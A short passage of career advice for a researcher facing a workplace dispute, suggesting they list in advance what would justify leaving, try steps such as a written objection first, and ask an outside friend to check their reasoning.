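It is probably best to list, before any dispute, what would justify leaving and what to try first, such as a written objection or a move to another team. A trusted friend outside the company, who has less at stake, could read the list and point out when the researcher is making excuses to stay or go. Without a plan, someone with a year's savings may quit after one bad meeting, while a colleague with none may accept something they had always said they would refuse to do.
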